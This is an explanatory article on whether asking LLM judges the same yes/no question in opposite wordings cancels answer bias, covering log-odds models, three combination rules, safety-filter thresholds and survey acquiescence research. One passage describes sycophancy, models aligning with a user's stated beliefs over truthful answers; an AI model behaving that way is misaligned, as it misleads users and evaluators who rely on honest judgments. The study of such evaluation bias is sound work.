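# Asking AI judges the same question in opposite wordings: does it cancel bias?

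## The problem and the proposed remedy

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade, classify or compare texts, usually texts that other models wrote. Developers often put the task as a yes/no question, and the verdict can depend on whether the question asks if a text has a property or lacks it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, their study of 14 judges. They showed GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a response to a request for a video game glorifying war and violence against civilians, and asked whether the response gave concrete guidance that would make this possible. GPT-5 answered "yes", citing the shooter format, the realistic missions and the weapons. In a separate prompt, they asked whether the same response avoided giving such guidance. GPT-5 again answered "yes", saying the description was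 generic and contained no concrete steps.

One of the two answers must be wrong. Someone who had asked only whether the response gave guidance would have recorded a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training), and someone who had asked only whether it avoided giving guidance would have recorded a safe response. Neither would have noticed a problem, because each explanation sounds reasonable by itself. A judge can also answer "no" to both questions, as GPT-5 did for a response about stealing from a charity. It called the text too vague to count as guidance in one explanation and too specific to count as avoiding guidance in the other.

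The proposed remedy is to ask the judge both questions every time and average the answers. A question's polarity is the side of the judgment it names, such as "harmful" or "safe". A reversed pair is two questions about the same item that name opposite sides, so "yes" to one should go with "no" to the other. Before averaging, the developer reverses one answer, so that "yes, it is safe" becomes "no, it is not harmful". A judge that leans toward "yes" will lean toward "harmful" on one question and "safe" on the other, and these leans cancel if they are equally strong. Questionnaire designers have long done something similar with people by wording half of the questions in the opposite direction.

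### Judges, reward models and self-critique

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four formats for a judge's task: a score, a yes/no question, a comparison of two texts, and a choice among several options. It formally defines the verdict as whatever the model generates from the item joined to a context, which is mostly the prompt template. The wording of the question is therefore part of the input, and nothing in this setup guarantees that a model will treat two equivalent wordings alike.

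LLM judges are now widely used, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments in production. But in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) cite an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

A yes/no judge needs a threshold, and wording can change which responses cross it. Suppose a judge gives four responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of being harmful, and the developer blocks the two above 0.5. If a change of wording adds 0.15 to every probability, the developer blocks three, although the judge still ranks the responses in the same order. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a roughly similar shift when they varied prompts and models (though not polarity). Their judges saw 600 question-answer pairs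 together with the right answers and had to mark each answer correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and design choices rarely changed it much. Those choices had a larger effect on leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it marked a wrong answer correct. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. This matters for a safety filter because letting a dangerous response through and blocking a harmless one have quite different consequences.

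A reward model scores responses, and its scores serve as the training signal for another model. The effect of a shifted threshold depends on the type of reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the classic type learns from pairs of responses in which one was preferred. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that response i beats response j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

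That protection disappears when the reward comes from an LLM judge answering yes/no questions. A shifted threshold turns some "no" answers into "yes" and leaves others alone, so it does not shift every score by the same amount. Several common training algorithms sample a group of responses to one prompt and reward each relative to the rest. If a lenient judge passes the whole group, every response is average and the model learns nothing from the differences between them. Developers also use rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks one at a time, and these can mix polarities. One rubric template that Lambert reprints gives positive weights to essential criteria and negative weights to pitfalls. A judge that tends to answer "yes" would give both too much credit and too many penalties, and the net effect would depend on how many criteria of each kind the rubric contains.

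In self-critique, a model examines its own output and revises it based on what it finds. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the simplest deliberative loop. In a well-known version from Anthropic, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first let a model answer a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They then told it to "identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", along with a list of related faults, and finally to rewrite the response without them. The critique request has a polarity because it names only the harmful side and presupposes that there is harm to find.

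Other systems use the critique to decide whether to revise at all. The research agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) score their own work and revise it only if the score falls below a set threshold, for up to three rounds. When three such agents reviewed the same set of papers, the strictest agent's average score was 2.8 points lower than the most lenient agent's, so whether a draft gets revised may depend as much on the critic as on the draft. A lenient critic can also miss most of the errors it is meant to catch. One version of the self-critic in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), trained only by imitation, approved 94.3% of correct reasoning steps but caught only 31.1% of faulty ones.

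### Four different things called framing bias

Framing bias in an AI judge is a change of verdict caused by a change in wording that leaves the question's content the same. The literature uses the term more loosely, and at least four distinct effects are called framing bias or are closely related to it. Asking the question in opposite wordings does not help with all of them.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The concept comes from survey research, where, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), people agree independently of what they actually believe. A yes-bias is a narrower pull toward the word "yes", whichever side of the judgment it supports, and a no-bias is the same pull toward "no". On a plain question like "is this harmful?", acquiescence and yes-bias look identical because saying "yes" and agreeing are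 the same act. Changing the answer labels distinguishes them. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, which should weaken a pull toward the word but not real agreement. Hwang and colleagues use "acquiescence bias" for the overall share of "yes" answers across a reversed pair, which could come from either source, and Parikh argues that Braun's design cannot separate the two.

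Averaging the answers to the two opposite wordings can cancel a judge's bias toward agreeing or toward the word "yes" itself. "Yes" supports opposite verdicts in the two questions, so either bias pushes the verdicts in opposite directions. The effects cancel only if the bias is equally strong both times. Parikh makes the same reservation about a related design, which asks about both options of a choice. There, a pull toward "yes" or "no" cancels only if it does not change with the cue.

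The framing effect, in its original sense, is a reaction to how the facts are described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. With this wording, 72% of 152 respondents chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman showed that preferences reverse when the programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option becomes one under which 400 people die. Later studies tested language models for the same effect. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) gave chatbots both versions of a disease problem, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) stated the same quantity either as a positive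 percentage or as the complementary negative one.

These experiments vary the description and keep the question fixed, while a reversed pair varies only the question. Suppose a judge is assessing medical advice that says 90% of patients survive an operation, and this phrasing makes the advice look safer than "10% die" would. The judge reads the same sentence whether the question is "is this harmful?" or "is this safe?", so both answers tilt toward "safe" and averaging them leaves the whole tilt in place. Cancelling it would require rewording the advice. Hwang and colleagues say explicitly that by "framing" they mean negation, not gain-loss framing.

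Another bias is deference to a user's stated opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition: responses that align with the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a model that echoes a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a common test, which varies the user's stance while keeping the task the same. If a user writes "I think this reply is fine" above both halves of a reversed pair, deference pushes both answers toward "safe", and averaging doesn't remove it. Averaging can help when the question itself carries the opinion. "This is safe, right?" and "this is harmful, right?" signal opposite opinions, so equal deference to each would cancel, much as a yes-bias does.

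Another usage falls between these. In *FramingQA* (2026), each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one, and the worry is that a model reasons from a false presupposition in the question, without any social pressure. Something like this could affect judges, since a question about harm may lead the model to look for evidence of harm. A reversed pair helps if a question about safety leads the model to look equally hard for evidence of safety, but not if both questions mostly lead it to think about danger.

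### Variants of the remedy

A developer can ask the two questions in separate calls, as Hwang and colleagues did, or in one prompt. Separate calls cost about twice as much but keep the answers independent. In a single prompt, the model generates its second answer with the first in its context and can make the two match. Matching answers are then weak evidence that wording had no effect, since the first may have been biased and the second may have followed it.

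The result also depends on the form of the answer. If the judge answers only yes or no, the average can take only three values, and a contradictory pair like the one about the video game lands exactly in the middle. The developer still needs a rule for such cases, perhaps to abstain or to ask a person. The developer can get a finer-grained answer by reading off the probability that the model assigns to "yes", asking repeatedly and counting the answers, or requesting a rating. But turning a safety rating from 1 to 7 into a harm rating assumes that the two scales are mirror images, and models do not treat scales as interchangeable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average deviation from human ratings by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range.

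There are also two ways to reverse a question. A negated question adds "not" ("is it not harmful?"), while an opposite-term question uses an antonym ("is it safe?"). Hwang and colleagues used a mixture across their four tasks: "truthful" against "not truthful", "toxic" against "non-toxic", grammatically "correct" against "incorrect", and "provide" guidance against "avoid" it. Negation gives an exact logical opposite but makes the question awkward. English speakers disagree about what "no" means in reply to "is it not harmful?", and a model may misread the "not" without having any bias toward a word.

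Antonyms read more naturally, but some replies may fit neither word. A rude and useless reply might be neither harmful nor safe in the developer's sense, so a judge could fairly answer "no" to both questions. Parikh's items show this problem clearly. A model with no preference can sensibly answer "no" when asked whether Luna is the better name for a cat, and "no" again when asked whether Willow is.

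### Three claims to test

People who recommend the reversed pair may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the pair detects bias. If the two answers don't mirror each other, the wording has changed the verdict. Testing this doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require some allowance for randomness, because a model can contradict itself when asked the identical question twice. Hwang and colleagues ran such repeats on one judge for this reason. Matching answers don't rule out bias, because a judge that strongly favors "safe" on both questions gives a perfectly matched pair. *Reliability without Validity* reports a similar problem with repeated questions, where judges that were highly consistent from one run to the next often had a severe bias toward an answer's position.

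A stronger claim is that combining the answers removes the bias from the score, leaving the model's stance. A stance is the judgment the model would give if the form of the question had no effect. It can't be observed directly, but an experimenter can change the wording or the answer labels in other ways and see whether the combined score changes. The claim gains support if the score stays the same and loses support if it doesn't.

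Most users probably care about the claim that the combined judgment is more accurate, meaning it agrees more often with the correct label or with careful human raters. This doesn't follow from the other two claims. A judge may be unaffected by wording and still be mistaken about what is dangerous. Removing a bias can even reduce accuracy. If a model is too quick to see harm but is also biased toward answering "no", the two errors partly offset each other on the single question "is this harmful?", and cancelling the bias toward "no" removes that offset. A fair test of accuracy needs trusted labels and a comparison with asking the question twice in the same wording, because averaging several answers can help by itself. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement by averaging a model's probabilities over five samples, without reversing the wording.

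## What combining the two answers can cancel

Whether averaging removes a bias depends on how the bias enters the judge's answers. The usual assumption is that the judge has an underlying view of the text and the form of the question adds a fixed push toward "yes" or "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, writes this assumption as a formula and fits it to models' verdicts on moral dilemmas. A simplified version of that formula shows when a reversed pair helps and when it does harm.

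### A constant pull toward "yes"

Let h be the probability that the judge answers "yes" to "is this harmful?", and s the probability that it answers "yes" to "is this safe?" about the same text. Probability is an awkward unit for measuring a push, because a judge already at 0.95 cannot rise by another 0.1. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5. Log-odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73, and log-odds of 3 to 0.95.

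Let θ be the judge's stance, expressed as the log-odds of "harmful", and let b be the pull toward "yes". The model is then:

log-odds of h = θ + b

log-odds of s = −θ + b

The stance changes sign in the second line because "yes" now supports the opposite verdict, but the pull keeps its sign because it favours the same word both times. Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result leaves only the stance, θ, however large the pull is. Adding the two lines and halving the result leaves b, so the same two answers also give an estimate of the pull.

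A simpler measure of the pull is the pair gap, h + s − 1. It is zero if the two answers mirror each other, positive if the judge favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The gap also depends on how decided the judge is, because the same pull barely moves a probability near 0 or 1. A pull of 1 produces a gap of 0.44 when the stance is −0.5 but only 0.04 when the stance is −4. A small gap on a set of easy texts is therefore weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. Huang fits a separate parameter for how sharply a model switches verdicts, partly to tell real robustness from this effect. To deal with the same effect, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) repeats its comparison of two systems on only the questions where both gave similar probabilities.

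### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose a text is harmless, and that without any bias the judge would give it a 0.378 chance of being harmful, which is a stance of −0.5. Now add a pull of 1 toward "yes". On "is this harmful?" the log-odds become −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so h is 0.622 and the verdict from this question alone is wrong. On "is this safe?" they become 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so s is 0.818. That verdict is right, though the judge is too sure of it. There are three common rules for turning the two answers into one probability of "harmful", and here all of them restore the right verdict:

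| Rule | Formula | Bias that it cancels exactly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average | average the log-odds of h and of 1 − s, then convert back | the same amount added to both log-odds | 0.378 |
| Balanced score | (h + 1 − s) / 2 | the same amount added to both probabilities | 0.402 |
| Division by the total | h / (h + s) | both probabilities multiplied by the same factor | 0.432 |

The log-odds average gives back the original 0.378 because the example was built with a pull on the log-odds scale. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, arrived at the same rule by thinking about bets. Treat h and s as the prices of a bet on "harmful" and a bet on "safe". A trader may move each price, and gains log(new price) − log(old price) on whichever bet comes true, with the matching amount, computed from one minus each price, on the bet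 that fails. If the two prices don't mirror each other, the trader can move them to p and 1 − p and profit whatever the truth is. The guaranteed profit is largest when both outcomes pay the same:

2 log p − log h − log(1 − s) = 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − h) − log s

Solving for p gives the closed form for arbitraging a forecast against its negation:

p = √(h(1 − s)) / (√(h(1 − s)) + √((1 − h)s))

The formula for p is equivalent to averaging the log-odds of h and 1 − s and converting the result back to a probability. The guaranteed profit also measures how inconsistent the two answers are. It is about 0.23 in the example and zero when the answers mirror each other.

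The balanced score is simpler. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to extract yes-or-no answers from a model's internal activations. Instead of reversing the question, they attached "Yes" and "No" to the same question and trained a small classifier to give each version a probability of being true. They then averaged the probability for "Yes" with one minus the probability for "No".

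If the pull acts on log-odds, the balanced score comes out closer to 0.5 than it should, but it never crosses to the wrong side as long as the two pulls are equal. Even a pull of 4 would leave the example at 0.491. The verdict therefore stays the same with a threshold of 0.5, but not necessarily with other thresholds. A developer who blocks everything above 0.4 would let this text through at its unbiased score of 0.378 but block it at its balanced score of 0.402.

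Dividing by the total suits a different kind of bias, one that multiplies the confidences by a shared factor. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model that knows little about a subject is suggestible, so merely putting a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that a person it knows nothing about was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990. They assume that the model inflates its confidence in related claims by roughly the same factor. If exactly one of the claims is true, the unbiased confidences should sum to 1, so dividing each reported confidence by the reported total removes the factor. For a reversed pair, the total is the sum of the two confidences.

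The rules differ most when the judge rejects both descriptions. With h = 0.02 and s = 0.01, the balanced score is 0.505, the log-odds average is 0.587 and division gives 0.667. Division therefore turns two near-certain "no" answers into a fairly firm "harmful". Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoid this by never dividing by a total below 1, so they would leave h at 0.02. The log-odds average also has trouble at the extremes, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. When Li and colleagues measured inconsistency in log-odds, they first moved every probability into the range 0.01 to 0.99, and the size of their result depended on those limits.

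The balanced score has one guarantee that holds whatever the pulls are. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) derives it for the Brier loss, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if not). For any exactly opposite pair, the balanced score's loss is lower than the average loss of the two separate answers by a quarter of the squared pair gap. In the example the text is harmless, so "is this harmful?" has a loss of 0.387 and "is this safe?" a loss of 0.033. Their average is 0.210, and the balanced score's loss is 0.162.

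This is less impressive than it sounds, because the developer would have done far better by asking only whether the text was safe. The guarantee protects someone who doesn't know which wording is better and would otherwise have picked one at random.

### When the pulls are unequal

So far the pull has been the same in both questions, but averaging can introduce an error when the pulls differ. Suppose "is this harmful?" has no pull, so h is 0.378 and the verdict is right. "Is this safe?" has a pull of 1.5 toward "no", perhaps because training made the model less likely to call anything safe. The log-odds of "yes" are then 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so s is 0.269 and the balanced score is 0.554, which makes the verdict wrong. The other two rules also give the wrong verdict, with scores of 0.562 for the log-odds average and 0.584 for division by the total.

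If b_h and b_s are the pulls toward "yes" in the "harmful" and "safe" questions, the log-odds average is θ + (b_h − b_s) / 2, so half the difference between the pulls remains. Here, that is 0.75, which moves the stance from −0.5 to +0.25.

The pulls don't have to be equal for averaging to help. If both favour the same word and the larger is less than three times the smaller, the log-odds average is closer to the stance than either answer alone. If the larger is more than three times the smaller, the answer with the smaller pull is closer than the average. If the pulls favour different words, the remaining error is the average of their sizes, so the combined answer can't be closer to the stance than the better of the two.

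A developer cannot tell from the two answers which situation applies. A different judge would also answer 0.378 and 0.269 if its stance were +0.25 (a 0.562 chance of "harmful") and it had a pull of 0.75 toward "no" in both questions. For that judge, the log-odds average is exactly right. Two answers are not enough to work out three unknowns, the stance and the two pulls. Separating them takes further evidence, such as other wordings, other answer labels or texts with known answers. Huang estimates the stance separately, from ratings on numerical scales instead of yes/no answers.

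The pull may not usually be equal in both wordings. Li and colleagues found that one model's stated probabilities were on average 0.009 too high for plain statements and 0.046 too high for negated ones, so averaging the pair would leave a bigger error than asking the plain question alone.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, provide more indirect evidence. They estimate a model's bias toward each possible answer from about 100 questions, chosen so that every answer is correct equally often, and subtract it from the model's log-probabilities on new questions. This is the additive model applied to a single wording. When they applied the correction from one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. The formats differed in their instructions and worked examples, not in polarity, but if adding an instruction changes the bias, reversing the question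 could easily change it too.

Corrections of this kind are also the main alternative to asking twice. Burns and colleagues used a version that needs no labelled examples. They moved the threshold on the log-odds scale until a model chose each of the two answers half the time, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average. This works if each answer is correct for half of the items, as in their balanced datasets, but a developer of a harm filter rarely knows what share of the texts is harmful. Asking the question in both wordings requires neither that share nor any labels, but the developer has to assume that the pull is equal in both wordings.

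### When the questions are not exact opposites

Adding "not" produces an exact opposite only if the judge takes the "not" into account. Suppose a judge is 0.9 sure that a text is harmful but skips over the negation in "is it not harmful?". It gives 0.9 for both wordings. Reversing the second answer turns it into 0.1, so the average is 0.5 and the judge's clear answer is lost. If the judge misses the "not" only some of the time, the balanced score moves part of the way toward 0.5. Negatives also take people longer to process and cause them to make more errors, according to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015).

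A few clearly harmful and clearly harmless texts should show whether a judge is biased toward "yes" or is missing the "not". If the bias is strong enough, the judge answers "yes" to both wordings, whether the text is harmful or harmless. If it misses the "not", it answers "yes" to both wordings for harmful texts and "no" to both for harmless ones. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) similarly distinguishes models that are blind to negation from models that agree with whatever is proposed.

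Careful wording may reduce the problem. Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" because "Is the label not X?" can sound like a leading question. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control, to see whether their results depended on the negation itself.

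An antonym avoids the "not", but it isn't always an exact negation. Aristotle distinguished contradictories, exactly one of which must be true, like "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise", from contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. Some antonyms leave nothing in between, such as "odd" and "even" for whole numbers, but "good" and "bad" are contraries because an act may be neither.

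"Harmful" and "safe" probably behave more like "good" and "bad". An unbiased judge reading about an untested home remedy might give a 0.3 chance that the text is harmful, 0.2 that it is safe, and 0.5 that neither word fits. Its answers to the two questions, h = 0.3 and s = 0.2, correctly report those probabilities. Yet the balanced score is 0.55, because it counts half of the middle category as harmful, and the developer blocks the text. The other two rules also give results above 0.5, and the pair gap of −0.5 looks just like a bias toward "no".

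"Should" and "should not" cause the same difficulty. Elkins and Chun put proposals to models in both forms, for example that a hospital should, or should not, override a patient's refusal of treatment. Someone who thinks overriding is permissible but not required can reject both. Elkins and Chun therefore treat disagreement with "should not" only as a sign that the model doesn't prohibit the action, so their endorsement figures are upper bounds. This hardly mattered in their data, as human coders found an explicit judgment of permissibility in only one of 198 responses.

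Unlike a developer's own texts, datasets can guarantee that the two members of a pair are exact opposites. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses three kinds of pair: a claim and its negation, two answers of which the dataset counts exactly one as correct, and the labels "positive" and "negative" for a film review. A model that accepts both members of any such pair must be wrong about one, so a researcher can find errors without knowing the correct labels. But the film-review labels are exact opposites only because the dataset puts every review in one of two classes, whereas a real review can be mixed.

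Even when the opposite wording only adds "not", a judge may accept both wordings or neither if the negated word is vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often accept that someone is neither tall nor not tall, and may also accept that the person is both. "Harmful" is arguably at least as vague as "tall".

### Mistakes about the content

Combining the two answers doesn't remove a judge's mistakes about the text itself, even when the questions are perfectly opposite and the pulls are equal. A judge that treats any mention of bleach as dangerous might give ordinary cleaning instructions a 0.8 chance of being harmful and a 0.2 chance of being safe. These answers sum to 1, so the pair gap is zero and all three rules return 0.8. The rules preserve the judge's stance, and the mistake is part of that stance. A judge can also pass the test without any knowledge of the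 subject. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly consistent under negation.

### Bare yes/no answers

If the judge returns only a word, h and s can each be only 0 or 1, which leaves four outcomes:

| "Is this harmful?" | "Is this safe?" | Balanced score | Pair gap | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | The judge considers the text harmful |
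| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | The judge considers the text safe |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | No verdict: possibly a pull toward "yes", or chance |
| No | No | 0.5 | −1 | No verdict: possibly a pull toward "no", chance, or a text that is neither |

If the two answers contradict each other, they tie, which flags the text but does not correct the verdict. Under the additive model, if the pull is equal in both wordings and the judge always gives its more probable answer, the flagged texts are exactly those whose stance is weaker than the pull. For example, with a pull of 1 toward "yes", a text with a stance of −0.5 gets two "yes" answers, which contradict each other. A text with a stance of −2 gets a "no" and a "yes", which agree on the right verdict.

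Ties can also be useful when the pulls are unequal. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.378 and 0.269, the bare answers would be "no" and "no". The developer would lose a correct verdict but would see that the two answers conflict, whereas the balanced score of 0.554 looks like an ordinary weak "harmful". Blocking every tied text makes the filter stricter, since a text passes only if the judge calls it both safe and not harmful.

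Many contradictions come from uncertainty. Suppose a judge with no bias gives "harmful" a probability of 0.378 and "safe" a probability of 0.622, and picks each answer at random with those probabilities. It will say "yes" to both or "no" to both 47% of the time. Adding the pull of 1 from the first example raises this only to 58%. Sadiekh and colleagues use the same calculation, the chance of agreeing with both statements plus the chance of disagreeing with both, as a "contradiction index" for matched harmful and safe statements. A high value can mean that the model is undecided rather than biased. A developer who gets only yes-or-no answers, without probabilities, would have to ask each question many times and compare the rates of "yes" to tell which it is.

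### Asking the same question twice

A reversed pair takes two calls, and averaging two calls reduces random error whatever their wording. Suppose each answer, in log-odds, has an independent random error with variance 1, and the judge has a pull of 1 toward "yes" in both questions. A single answer then has an average squared error of 2, with 1 from the pull and 1 from chance. Asking the same question twice and averaging halves the random part but leaves the pull, so the error is 1.5. The reversed pair also halves the random part but removes the pull, so the error is 0.5.

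Someone who compared the reversed pair with a single call would credit the opposite wording with the whole improvement from 2 to 0.5, although a third of it came from the extra call. The comparison is even more misleading with an unbiased judge, because repeating the same question would cut the error from 1 to 0.5, just as the reversed pair would. The fair control is therefore the same question asked twice. The guarantee about Brier loss doesn't solve this problem, because averaging any two answers to the same question gives a loss at or below their average loss, whether or not one came from a reversed question.

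The control should include repeats of both wordings. In the first worked example, "is this safe?" was a much better question than its opposite, and asking it twice might have beaten the mixed pair. The repeated calls also have to be able to return different answers. Imel and Qi included a condition that averaged two calls with the same wording, but they set the models to always pick the most likely next word, so both calls returned identical numbers and averaging them changed nothing. For a judge that runs this way, two paraphrases with the same polarity would be a more informative control.

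Repeats also matter for detecting bias, because chance alone can produce a pair gap. Imel and Qi consider two independent answers that are each 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The gap is zero on average, but its typical size on a single pair is 0.3. For this reason, Li and colleagues asked one of their systems every question twice. They used the differences between repeats to estimate the gap that a perfectly coherent system with the same amount of randomness would show, then compared the measured gap with that estimate.

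## Evidence from surveys of people

Survey researchers were already comparing opposite wordings in 1941. Asking both wordings cancels the pull toward "yes" only if that pull is equally strong in each, and their experiments tested whether it is. The experiments also revealed problems with reversed questions that are unrelated to this pull.

### The dispute over the F-scale

In 1947 Theodor Adorno and others designed the California F-scale (the F stands for "fascist") to measure how authoritarian a person's personality is. Its statements covered themes such as submitting to authority and punishing people who break with convention, and agreement always counted as the authoritarian answer. Someone who agreed with everything out of politeness would therefore score as high as a committed authoritarian.

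The psychologist Douglas Jackson wrote a second version of a questionnaire in which every statement had the opposite meaning, and gave both versions to the same people. Those who agreed with the original statements should have rejected the reversed ones. Instead, people who agreed more with one version also tended to agree more with the other, and Jackson concluded that they were agreeing regardless of content. There is another possible explanation. Many of the statements were truisms, and people can sincerely accept two truisms that seem to conflict, such as "it is better to give than to receive" and "never a lender nor a borrower be".

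The one-way wording also distorted comparisons between groups. Researchers had reported that less educated people were more authoritarian. In *The American Voter* (1960), Campbell, Converse, Miller and Stokes showed that this result came only from acquiescence, because less educated respondents agreed more often regardless of the statement.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that most psychologists eventually decided that people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content was a small problem in psychological tests. But they cite Campbell and colleagues as evidence that this may not hold for surveys of the public. Meanwhile, test designers wrote balanced versions of the F-scale, a test of authoritarianism, in which agreeing counts as authoritarian on some statements and anti-authoritarian on others.

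### How far people lean toward agreeing

A person who sees both a statement and its opposite may notice and make the two answers match. To avoid this, researchers can use a split sample, giving one wording to a random half of the respondents and the opposite wording to the other half. The two halves hold the same views on average, so any large difference in the views they report must come from the wording.

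Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran a well-known series of these experiments. Kalton and Schuman report one in which half of the respondents said whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States. The other half responded to the same statement with "individuals" and "social conditions" swapped. In the first group, 59.6% blamed individuals by agreeing. In the second, 43.2% blamed individuals by disagreeing. If everyone either agreed or disagreed, the other 56.8% of the second group blamed social conditions, so a majority of each group agreed with the statement it was shown. Averaging the two estimates of the share who blamed individuals gives 51.4%, close to an even split.

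Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed several kinds of evidence about acquiescence and put the average effect at about 10%:

| Comparison | Number of studies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a statement or disagreeing with its opposite | 10 | 52% agreed, 42% disagreed with the opposite |
| Giving the same answer to both statements | 7 | 22% agreed with both, 10% disagreed with both |
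| Agreeing with a statement or choosing the same view from two options | 8 | 14 percentage points more for agreeing |
| Correlation between answers to opposite statements | more than 40 | −0.22, where a strong negative correlation was expected |

In the notation for AI judges, 52% against 42% is a pair gap of 0.10, and 22% against 10% is a pair gap of 0.12. Each gap adds together the pull in both wordings, so if the pull is equally strong in each, it shifts the result of a single question by half the gap, or about five percentage points.

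The comparison with a choice between two options doesn't fit this as well. HuffPost describes a 1974 experiment with this format, in which half of the respondents said whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than women", and the other half chose between competing statements. If the choice format were free of bias, the share who agree with a statement should exceed the share who choose it by about five points on average, not 14. The averages come from different sets of studies, which may explain part of the difference. Kalton and Schuman also suggest that spelling out an alternative can introduce new issues and so change what people are choosing between.

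Contradictory answers alone are weak evidence of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the seven studies where people judged both a statement and its opposite, 32% contradicted themselves. About 22% agreed with both statements and about 10% disagreed with both. Carelessness or a vague statement could produce either contradiction, so only the 12-point difference suggests acquiescence.

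Other experiments don't use opposite statements, so badly reversed statements can't explain their results. Krosnick describes studies in which people had to guess the answers an experimenter was imagining, without hearing any questions. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". People also answer factual yes/no questions correctly more often when the correct answer is "yes".

### Estimates of conspiracy belief

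Acquiescence distorts a survey most when the belief is rare. If 2% of people hold a belief and 5% of everyone else agrees out of habit, the survey will show about 7%, and most of the people counted as believers won't hold the belief.

In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), Hill and Roberts found that 27 of 28 published studies asking people about false or conspiratorial statements had used an agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false format. They then put 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts to thousands of people in the United States and China. For each question, they randomly gave each respondent either the original wording or a reversed one, such as "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump".

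The original wording produced a higher estimate of belief for 52 of the 53 questions. The differences varied widely. For the claim that the US government planned the attacks of September 11, the original wording lowered the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. For the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, it raised the estimate among respondents in China by 43 points. Some of the results for other questions, with the average of the two wordings added, are:

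| Statement | Original wording | Reversed wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% | 43% |
| Trump refused to say in a debate whether he would concede if he lost | 53% | 32% | 42.5% |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% | 66% |
| Regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% | 18% |

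Some of these pairs are not exact opposites. The original statement about violence included "sometimes", which the reversed version left out, so someone who thinks violence is needed occasionally but not generally could consistently agree with both. To check whether such cases explained their result, Hill and Roberts separated out 35 questions with an unambiguous reversal. The average bias was slightly larger for these (8.9 points) than for the ambiguous ones (7.3). Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the bias.

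Their correction applies the balanced score to groups. They average the two estimates to get the level of belief and take half the difference as the bias. They warn that this depends on the untested assumption that acquiescence is equally strong in both wordings, and they recommend also publishing the results for each wording separately. Because each person sees only one version, the method corrects the average for a population but not any individual's answer.

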